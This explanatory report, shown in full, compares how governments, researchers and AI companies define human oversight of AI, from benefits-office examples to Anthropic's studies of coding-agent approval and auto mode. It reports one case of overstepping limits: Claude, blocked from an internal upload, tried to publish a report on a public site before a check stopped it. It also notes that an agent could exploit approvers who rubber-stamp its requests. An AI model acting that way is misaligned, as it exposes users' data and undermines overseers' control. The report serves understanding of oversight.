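# What role should humans play in keeping AI systems safe? The disagreement among governments, academia and industry

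## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement by which people monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it. Policymakers, AI companies and the organisations that use AI now treat it as a main safeguard, but they agree much less about what the person should do. The person could approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the system run and step in when something goes wrong, set limits before the system starts, or answer for the results afterwards. Each job needs different staff, hours and tools, so a rule that requires "human oversight" without specifying the job leaves it unclear what an organisation must provide.

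*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the best-known phrase in the debate, "human in the loop", to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it was the person who authorised a consequential action, and in machine learning it was someone whose responses helped to train the system further. Ethics guidelines that the European Commission published in 2019 use the phrase alongside two others, "human on the loop" and "human in command".

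### Three arrangements in a benefits office

A system run by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows the differences. People who claim Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The public record of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of each request before the department pays. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the model learned from past fraudulent claims. It gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review.

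Suppose the office refuses an advance only after an official has agreed. This puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. The official sees one request at a time, with the claimant's details and perhaps the score. The request waits until the official acts, so in principle the official can take as long as the case needs, but in practice the time available depends on the length of the queue. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, gives the extreme case of social media moderators who must judge each flagged item within seconds. The benefits official can change only the outcome of the request under review. If the office pays every request below the threshold without review, nobody is in the loop for those requests.

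According to DWP's fairness assessment of the *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the employee who handles a flagged request gets no risk rating and does not know that a model referred it. The department counts this as a protection against human bias, and calls the constant presence of a human its "ultimate safeguard". But an employee who does not know about the model can judge every request well without noticing that the model keeps flagging the wrong people. Someone else has to look for that, and the department also runs regular statistical checks for unfair treatment.

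A supervisor is on the loop when the system pays or refuses claims by itself while the supervisor watches and can step in. The supervisor sees totals and alerts on a screen, along with a few flagged cases, and no one looks at most of the claims. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should flag cases such as those where income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or where there are signs of hardship that no document proves. The supervisor can reverse a decision, take over a case or halt the system, but only before the decision takes effect. That could give them a night if the office holds payments until morning, or no time at all.

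A human in command decides whether, where and within what limits to use the system, but does not review individual decisions. In the benefits office, this is a senior official who reads error rates, complaints, appeals and the statistical checks, and has weeks or months to think. The official can move the threshold, exclude certain kinds of claim or withdraw the system, but cannot help a claimant who needs money within days.

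Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that having a person "in the loop" differs in kind from having one "on the loop". The process can't produce a decision without the person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can redirect a process that runs anyway. For example, two officials might review the same cases on the same screen, but one must agree to each refusal before it goes out, while the other's refusals go out at five o'clock unless the official objects. If both go home ill at noon, the first office refuses nobody that afternoon, while the second refuses everyone on the list.

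Baum and Laux also divide oversight by when it happens. A person may watch the system in real time or review its logs every week. Weekly review comes too late for claims already decided but can correct later ones. The person may also set limits in advance and revise them as results come in, which overlaps a good deal with being in command. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the same scheme and predicts that delayed review will spread, since it scales better as systems do more on their own.

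Two papers use different criteria to choose between approval and supervision. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) bases the choice on timing, with approval for separate decisions that have long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervision for actions that come too fast for a person to approve. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, base it on risk, with approval for medium and high risk and supervision for low risk. These rules conflict when a system is both dangerous and fast. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which nobody can approve or veto as it happens. A person can only adjust beforehand when it triggers.

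The labels are also used inconsistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, which by the gate test is a human in the loop. The Commission's guidelines, under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight*, define "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which they say is often "neither possible nor desirable". This definition is looser than compulsory approval. The safest way to interpret a label is to check what the system does when the person does nothing.

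### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a second distinction, between control and oversight, using "oversight" in a narrower sense. Control acts before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight works after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to find failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. In the benefits office, a software rule that bars the system from refusing certain claimants and an official who must sign each refusal are both forms of control. An appeals panel is oversight. The supervisor at the screen does some of both, since watching is what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight and pressing "stop" is control. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm always needs some form of control to do so.

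The distinction between control and oversight after the fact matters because they fail in different ways. Control needs either limits written in advance or a person who can understand the situation and react before harm occurs. Oversight after the fact needs a way to detect the failure and, if it is to help the person harmed, a way to undo it. If a law requires only "human oversight", one office can point to its appeals form and another to a signature on every refusal. An inspector would have no basis for rejecting either and no way to know which failures to look for.

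Manheim and Homewood criticise the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, for taking the effectiveness of oversight for granted without defining what it requires. They say that drafts of the code of practice did not fill this gap and that standards bodies must now do so. The criticism goes a little far, since the Act does list things an overseer must be able to do, but it is stronger on how well the overseer must do them. Manheim and Homewood want developers and deployers to make a case for their oversight method that explains which risk it addresses, when it acts, what the person does, what makes it workable and how it could fail. In their view, stating that there is a human in the loop proves nothing, and without the supporting argument an outsider cannot tell real protection from "safety-washing".

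They also offer a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists, which is coverage times detection times remediation. Suppose officials review 10% of all refusals, recognise 60% of the wrong ones they review, and correct 90% of those. The office then corrects only about 5% of its wrong refusals (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9), but would seem much safer if it reported only the 60% detection rate.

Manheim and Homewood acknowledge a weakness in the scheme, which is that the same arrangement can be accurately described in two ways. If a human inspector works at the end of a factory line, one manager can describe the inspector as oversight of an automated line, and another as the human in the loop of a single larger system. Manheim and Homewood let management choose but ask that the choice be explicit. This helps outsiders, but it also lets an organisation choose the description that makes it look better.

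### Roles for the user of an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, whereas a benefits classifier produces one output per claim. Often the only person available to oversee the agent is the user who asked for the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by that user's role. Its running example is an agent that helps produce a research report.

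| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request, for example by suggesting search terms | Everything; the user plans and runs the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | The plan, the division of tasks and the agent's output; the user can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for advice along the way | The direction, through feedback; the user can pause the agent but may be unable to take over |
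| 4. Approver | Works alone until it hits an obstacle or an action that needs consent | A yes or no on those actions, and beforehand the list of actions that need one |
| 5. Observer | Does everything, including finding ways round obstacles | Nothing, apart from an emergency off-switch; the user can read the logs |

Moving from consultant to approver reduces the user's role more than it may seem. An agent at the third level might ask what the user wants from a report, while at the fourth it has already picked a format and asks for approval. The essay warns that users at this level may rubber-stamp requests, which an agent with aims contrary to its user's might exploit. It also points out that an agent told to seek consent for consequential actions must first recognise which actions are consequential. The approver is therefore in the loop only for the actions the agent submits, and at best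 on the loop for the rest.

The essay treats an agent's autonomy as a design choice separate from its ability, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask for approval before every step. It therefore proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To find that level, testers would have the agent attempt tasks alone, then add human help a little at a time until it succeeded. This procedure is in tension with the essay's premise, because how much help an agent needs depends largely on its ability. A certificate also would not show whether the person approving the agent's steps pays attention.

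### How attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The EDPS cites a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS observes that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Frequent agreement does not prove bias, since the tool may often have been right. A better test is how often people catch the machine's errors, which researchers have measured.

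Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. The AI company Anthropic describes it in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which discusses a coding agent that asked users for permission before running commands or modifying files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. It acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show whether users approve them out of fatigue or good judgment. Unlike automation bias, which can affect a person's first decision, approval fatigue builds up over many requests, so a designer can reduce it by asking less often.

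Management and working conditions can also lead staff to rubber-stamp a computer's output, and more alert staff would not have solved this problem in Australia or Poland. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many passed them through without proper review. The EDPS attributes this to management targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, job-centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

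### Audits and the parties to the dispute

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by someone with a defined degree of independence. The official in the benefits office decides whether a claimant should get the money, while an auditor uses records, samples of past decisions and interviews to assess whether the office's way of checking claims works. Audits are periodic and require some distance from the people under examination. According to Baum and Laux, when the person who operates a system is also the only plausible person to oversee it, an independent reviewer higher up can partly make up for the conflict. An audit also needs something to measure against, which is one reason for an organisation to define its oversight clearly, document it and match it to the risk, as a checklist from the EDPS (2026) asks. Manheim and Homewood warn that an audit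 of old logs depends on the auditor's ability to recognise an error in them.

Governments, companies and researchers disagree, within each group as well as between them, about what job the person overseeing an AI system should do, and what an auditor should look for depends on that job. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but the EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a person does not in itself produce better decisions. In industry, Anthropic's coding agent works by default without asking permission at each step. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's norm, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One from the energy sector wanted to reduce human involvement only gradually, as confidence grew, and in one defence case national law blocks the move altogether. Among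 researchers, Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign the work around the overseer's attention, while Manheim and Homewood doubt that any existing method is enough for some systems. Green, quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, would shift the main responsibility to institutional oversight, in which an organisation or public body reviews whether a system should be in use at all, and on what evidence.

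## What do governments require of human overseers?

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act give the most detailed legal description of a human overseer, but neither applies before December 2027. The US federal government requires oversight of its agencies' riskier AI systems and leaves each agency to decide what kind. China reserves some decisions for people. The UK has no general AI law, though a parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Officials within these governments also disagree about whether having a person review individual decisions protects anyone.

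### What the provider must build

EU law divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Both articles cover "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems used in fields that the Act lists, such as recruitment, policing and welfare benefits. Others are part of products that safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed fields that have little influence on decisions.

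The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including by providing suitable interface tools. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and the setting in which it works. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both.

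The article then lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below applies them to the benefits office from the previous section.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in a benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The official knows that the model learned from past fraud cases, and notices if it suddenly flags twice as many people |
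| Stay aware of automation bias | Training or on-screen warnings remind the official that a high score can be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The official knows whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or only a high rank |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The official can pay a claim that the model flagged |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | The official can switch the model off, and staff take over its queue |

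None of these abilities requires a person to approve each decision. A supervisor who watches the totals, reverses some outcomes and can halt the system could have all five, so Article 14 mostly describes a human on the loop. A provider may still design a stricter arrangement where the risk justifies it.

The list also sets no standard for how well overseers must perform. A provider must make it possible to override a wrong output, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that the overseer must catch. The wording on automation bias is especially mild. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a machine, but people who are aware of this tendency can still over-rely on the machine.

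DWP deals with the same bias in the opposite way, by hiding the model's role from the employee who handles a flagged request. Under Article 14, that employee could not serve as the overseer, because nobody can interpret or override an output without knowing it exists. An EU department with this design would have to appoint someone else who can see what the model does, and that person would lack the protection against bias that DWP's employee has.

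The provider must include a "stop" button, or something similar, that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". This is fairly simple in a benefits office with enough staff to process the claims by hand. It is harder for a machine that is carrying a load or giving a patient a drug, because an abrupt stop could cause harm. The provider has to work out in advance what a safe halt would be, because the person who presses the button will have no time to do so.

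### The two-person rule

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement puts humans in the loop. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who merely countersigns the first one's conclusion adds little.

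The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies have some of the most obvious uses for this technology, so national legislatures could remove much of the rule's effect.

Article 26 restores some protection when police search recorded material for a particular suspect. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it to make a first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They also may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output.

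### What the deployer must add

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The Polish job centres show why authority is a separate requirement from the ability to override. The software there allowed overrides, but managers discouraged or forbade them, so the offices would have failed a test of whether staff had the authority to use them.

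Neither article mentions workload or the time an overseer needs for each case. An EU inspector who found volume targets like those in Australia's Robodebt scheme would have to argue that the staff lacked "support", or that nobody could oversee the system "effectively" at that pace. The deployer could reply that Article 26 lets it organise its own resources, although it would still have to support the overseer.

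The deployer's other duties fall more to managers than to the person overseeing the system. The deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers of the stand-alone systems must inform the people whom the decisions concern.

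### A later start and an unfinished rulebook

These duties were due to begin for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, legislators adopted the law on 8 July 2026 and it entered into force on 27 July. The rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act where fewer obligations apply directly, and the Commission must write separate safety rules for machinery.

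Many older systems will be exempt for longer. The law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that a stand-alone system already on the market by 2 December 2027 comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare office could therefore run an old system without Article 14 oversight until then, and a private employer could keep using an old recruitment tool without such oversight for as long as the tool stayed largely unchanged.

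Technical standards are one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed to write these standards. Their draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. Orrick describes standards as a major difficulty in implementing the Act, one that helped drive the postponement. The amendment now requires the Commission to request unified standards, so that a company making an AI product can follow a single set for both the AI Act and the older product laws.

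The harmonised standard matters more for oversight than for some other duties, because words like "effectively" and "necessary" give a provider nothing to measure. National authorities have started to publish their own guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, for example, has a *Human oversight guideline* devoted to Article 14. Such guidance can show a company what a regulator expects, but it doesn't carry the legal presumption that a harmonised standard does.

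### US federal agencies

The main US federal rules bind the government's own agencies. They come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sent to agency heads in April 2025. The strictest parts concern "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that a long list of uses falls in this category, including detecting fraud in government services and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency that disagrees about a particular use must explain why in writing.

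OMB says a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency can't leave the category just by adding a reviewer. But an agency can still argue that the AI output isn't a "principal basis" for a decision, because its staff make the decision and the output is only one of the things they consider.

For high-impact systems, OMB requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". It relies more than the EU does on the procedure around the overseer, and has no equivalent of the EU's five abilities. Before deployment, the agency must test the system and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign for it. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system and, when appropriate, give people a timely human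 review and a chance to appeal.

OMB goes further than the EU articles in one respect by requiring agencies to assess AI operators periodically as well as train them. It doesn't say what the assessment should measure. An agency could give its operators an online quiz, or it could insert known errors into their cases and count how many they catch. These tests would measure very different aspects of the quality of its oversight.

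OMB also accepts that an automated safety mechanism sometimes cannot wait for a person's approval, because it may have to act at once to prevent harm. Emergency braking in a car poses the same problem. OMB still requires the agency to decide who oversees such a system and who is accountable for it.

The memorandum gave agencies a year to document that they follow these practices and requires them to stop any high-impact use that does not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from its high-impact rules, and limited pilot programmes can avoid most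 of those rules.

The category's boundary now matters in hiring. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not need the extra risk management. OMB's list includes pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to need it. The two positions are compatible if a recruiter forms an independent view of each applicant. But if the software ranks 500 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking largely determines the outcome for the other 480, even though a human makes every job offer.

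Federal policy towards private companies relies more on cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some states have gone further. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a California law, signed in September 2026, that from July 2027 will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output before the employer acts on it.

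In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's productivity system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. If dismissals went ahead unless a supervisor objected, the supervisor was on the loop, whereas the California law would put a person in the loop. SmarterArticles questions how much that achieves if the person checks the machine's conclusion against the machine's own productivity figures. To corroborate the conclusion usefully, the person would need other evidence, such as the worker's explanation of why the figures fell.

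### China's reserved decisions

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives people a right to an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their interests. They may also refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The affected person has to invoke these rights, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act places duties on the provider whether or not anyone complains.

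China's courts have a stricter rule. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court said in an opinion that AI may assist judges but may not replace them, however advanced the technology becomes. A judge must make the ruling and bears responsibility for it. The rule therefore applies even if an AI system would decide cases more accurately.

### Why governments want a person at all

One reason to require human oversight is that people can catch errors. Under Article 14, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) interprets the article the same way in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). If this were the only reason, the case for a human overseer would depend on how many errors people catch, and it would weaken as AI systems improved.

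The best case for the requirement also includes reasons that would apply even if the AI were very accurate. Someone who loses a benefit or a job has an interest in being able to challenge the decision. To do that, they need to know that AI played a part, get reasons that make sense, and put their case to someone with the power to change the result. In the UK Parliament's announcement of its human rights committee's report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, describes the basic aim as making sure that people know when AI is involved in decisions about them and can seek redress if it goes wrong. An official can also consider circumstances that no designer anticipated, such as hardship that does not appear in any document.

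Legitimacy is another reason for human oversight. A government exercises public power when it denies someone money or liberty, and citizens may reasonably expect an official to take responsibility for that act. OMB's list of things that can create risk includes using AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible. That expectation can be reasonable even if the official makes slightly more mistakes than the software would.

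Finally, a person must be accountable for the decision, because courts can question officials and ministers can dismiss them, but neither can do anything comparable to a classifier. For this reason, OMB requires a signature from the person who accepts the risk, and the Chinese rule holds the judge responsible.

These arguments are strong reasons to make someone responsible, but not always the same person. The right to a remedy requires someone who can reopen a case after a complaint, and accountability requires someone senior enough to change or withdraw the system. The case for approval before every decision is strongest where a later correction would come too late, as with a claimant who needs money this week. A junior official asked to do all of this may end up answering for a decision they had neither the time nor the information to judge.

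### The UK committee's objection

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a related objection in September 2026. It concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that UK law on AI is "patchy and confused" and that people harmed by AI may be unable to get redress. At least 13 UK regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

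The committee wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful human involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) explains the standard the committee proposed for people who review automated decisions. Reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and enough time to act on that view.

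This is hard to reconcile with DWP's description of the constant presence of a human as its "ultimate safeguard". By the committee's standard, the employee who handles a flagged request can reasonably be called independent, because they never see the risk rating. It is less clear that they are well enough informed, since someone who doesn't know about the referral can't explain to the claimant why the payment is late.

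Other parts of UK policy are closer to the committee's view. The government's *AI Playbook* of 2025, as Crick summarises it, calls for people to validate high-risk decisions and for ways to intervene and review. Under UK data protection law, human review helps to determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and is itself a compliance task, according to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils.

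The committee wants an AI Bill as well as better reviewers. Under the plan described in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and an independent regulator could take systems off the market. This institutional oversight would begin before any official reviewed a first case. The committee would also ban the development of very powerful systems that risk very serious and widespread harm, including those able to evade effective human control.

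The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often in a worse position to spot the risks. It wanted everyone in the supply chain to have legal duties that depend on their role. If a benefits office used an AI system, for example, the developer could not answer every complaint by blaming the official who approved the decision.

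These remain proposals. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it had produced no dedicated bill by the time of the report. It had two months to reply to the committee. The campaign group Privacy International, which gave evidence to the inquiry, notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

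### Financial regulators look at the whole process

Some financial regulators share the committee's doubts about the human in the loop but propose a different remedy. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. They would put more weight on the people who answer for the whole process, which this report calls a human in command, whereas the committee wants to make the reviewer better informed and more independent.

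The Bank of England had already heard this concern from industry. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that market participants saw traditional methods of validation and control under strain as generative AI and AI agents moved into core processes. This is useful testimony about what happens inside firms, but it doesn't settle what regulators should require, because the same firms would save money if regulators asked for fewer reviewers.

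In UK finance, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior staff individually accountable for their areas of a firm. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that this does not fully solve the problem of assigning responsibility for AI, because firms now use some AI systems to replace human decisions altogether and the regime predates tools with that much autonomy. If a manager approved a system after careful tests and it later behaved in a way nobody foresaw, it may be difficult to say what the manager should have done differently.

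The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, emphasizes explanation. One of its officials wants human bankers always to be able to tell customers and regulators how a bank uses AI and how it reaches its outcomes, Insurance Journal reported in *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). A bank could do this without having someone approve each decision, but someone would have to be able to reconstruct an individual case, which requires knowing more than the overall error rate.

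EU law partly allows for the preference for managing the whole process. Under Article 26, a bank can meet its duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes, but it must still assign human oversight to competent people with authority.

The committee and the financial executives probably differ partly because they have different responsibilities. A bank supervisor worries about failures that could damage a firm or a market, which often show up in totals such as losses, complaints or default rates. Those totals may not reveal when a system treats an individual wrongly, which is what concerns a human rights committee. If a lending model wrongly rejects one good applicant in a thousand, the bank's results will hardly change and the accountable manager may have no reason to look, but the applicant still needs someone who can reopen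 the case.

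## What role do AI companies want people to play?

Anthropic wants people to set an AI agent's task and limits, watch it work and step in when something goes wrong. It advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action. OpenAI's public proposals concern the earlier decision of whether to build a more capable system at all, while Meta stresses giving everyone an AI system of their own. Companies that buy AI report that their staff often do not know who is responsible for it. In November 2026, the heads of several developers argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions about society to very capable AI.

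### How people supervise a coding agent

The main evidence for Anthropic's position is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's February study of its own customers. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also sampled 998,481 "tool calls", or single actions by an agent, from the interface that other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models, but they could not link these actions into longer tasks. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Anthropic's model Claude classified them.

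At that time, users had to switch on automatic approval themselves. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

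Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each step, so they rarely need to interrupt it, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when it goes off course. The experienced users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. The company concludes that a rule requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policymakers to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

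The data support the claim about users' habits better than the advice about law. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention, but Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users caught. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic does not list danger among the common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented harm.

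Interruptions might also have risen without any increase in attention, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. The most experienced users were also unusually keen, and may have trusted the agent more from the start. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day.

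Anthropic acknowledges several limits to its study. It covered only Anthropic's own customers, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled tool calls and the overwhelming majority of work in Claude Code. Claude classified 73% of the tool calls as having a human in the loop in some way, but it sometimes did so when no human was involved, so the true figure is probably lower. The default settings also encouraged new users to approve actions by hand, so part of the shift may be people changing a setting.

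The focus on software matters most for the policy advice. A programmer can run code to check that it works and undo a change before release. Anthropic itself calls software "unusually amenable to supervisory oversight", and expects that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Claude rated only 0.8% of the sampled actions as irreversible. California's new rule on dismissals, by contrast, covers decisions that can take away someone's income, and a study of coding agents offers little evidence about whether a person should approve such decisions. The advice fits more easily with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which mostly calls for a human on the loop.

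Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. Claude found some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

Claude Code made up for some of this by stopping to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains its models to ask and counts this as a kind of oversight, but concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

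### Approving the plan

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) sets out where the company thinks human judgement is more useful. Users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. For longer tasks, Plan Mode has the agent present its whole plan before it starts. The user can edit and approve the plan (human in the loop) and can still interrupt the agent while it carries out the steps (human on the loop).

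People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic reported in August that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Some of that gap probably reflects taste, since a plan gives the user more to disagree with. Approving a plan also doesn't prevent the agent from improvising a harmful step when something fails. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Even a user who had read the plan carefully would have had no reason to expect this. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

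### An automated check becomes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made this check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. At first, large organisations and cloud customers had to opt in. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

In auto mode, a classifier checks whether each action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment before the agent carries it out. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. The user therefore hears mainly about actions the classifier has blocked, and nobody is asked to approve an action that it wrongly allows.

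Many users had already stopped checking each action. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Without an automated check, these people would often have had no check at all.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. It separately examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better-protected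 systems. An AI model also graded the harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on). This is difficult because users who no longer see each command have to know beforehand when a high-stakes one is coming. An employer can partly solve this problem by turning auto mode off for staff who work on live systems.

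### What Anthropic gains

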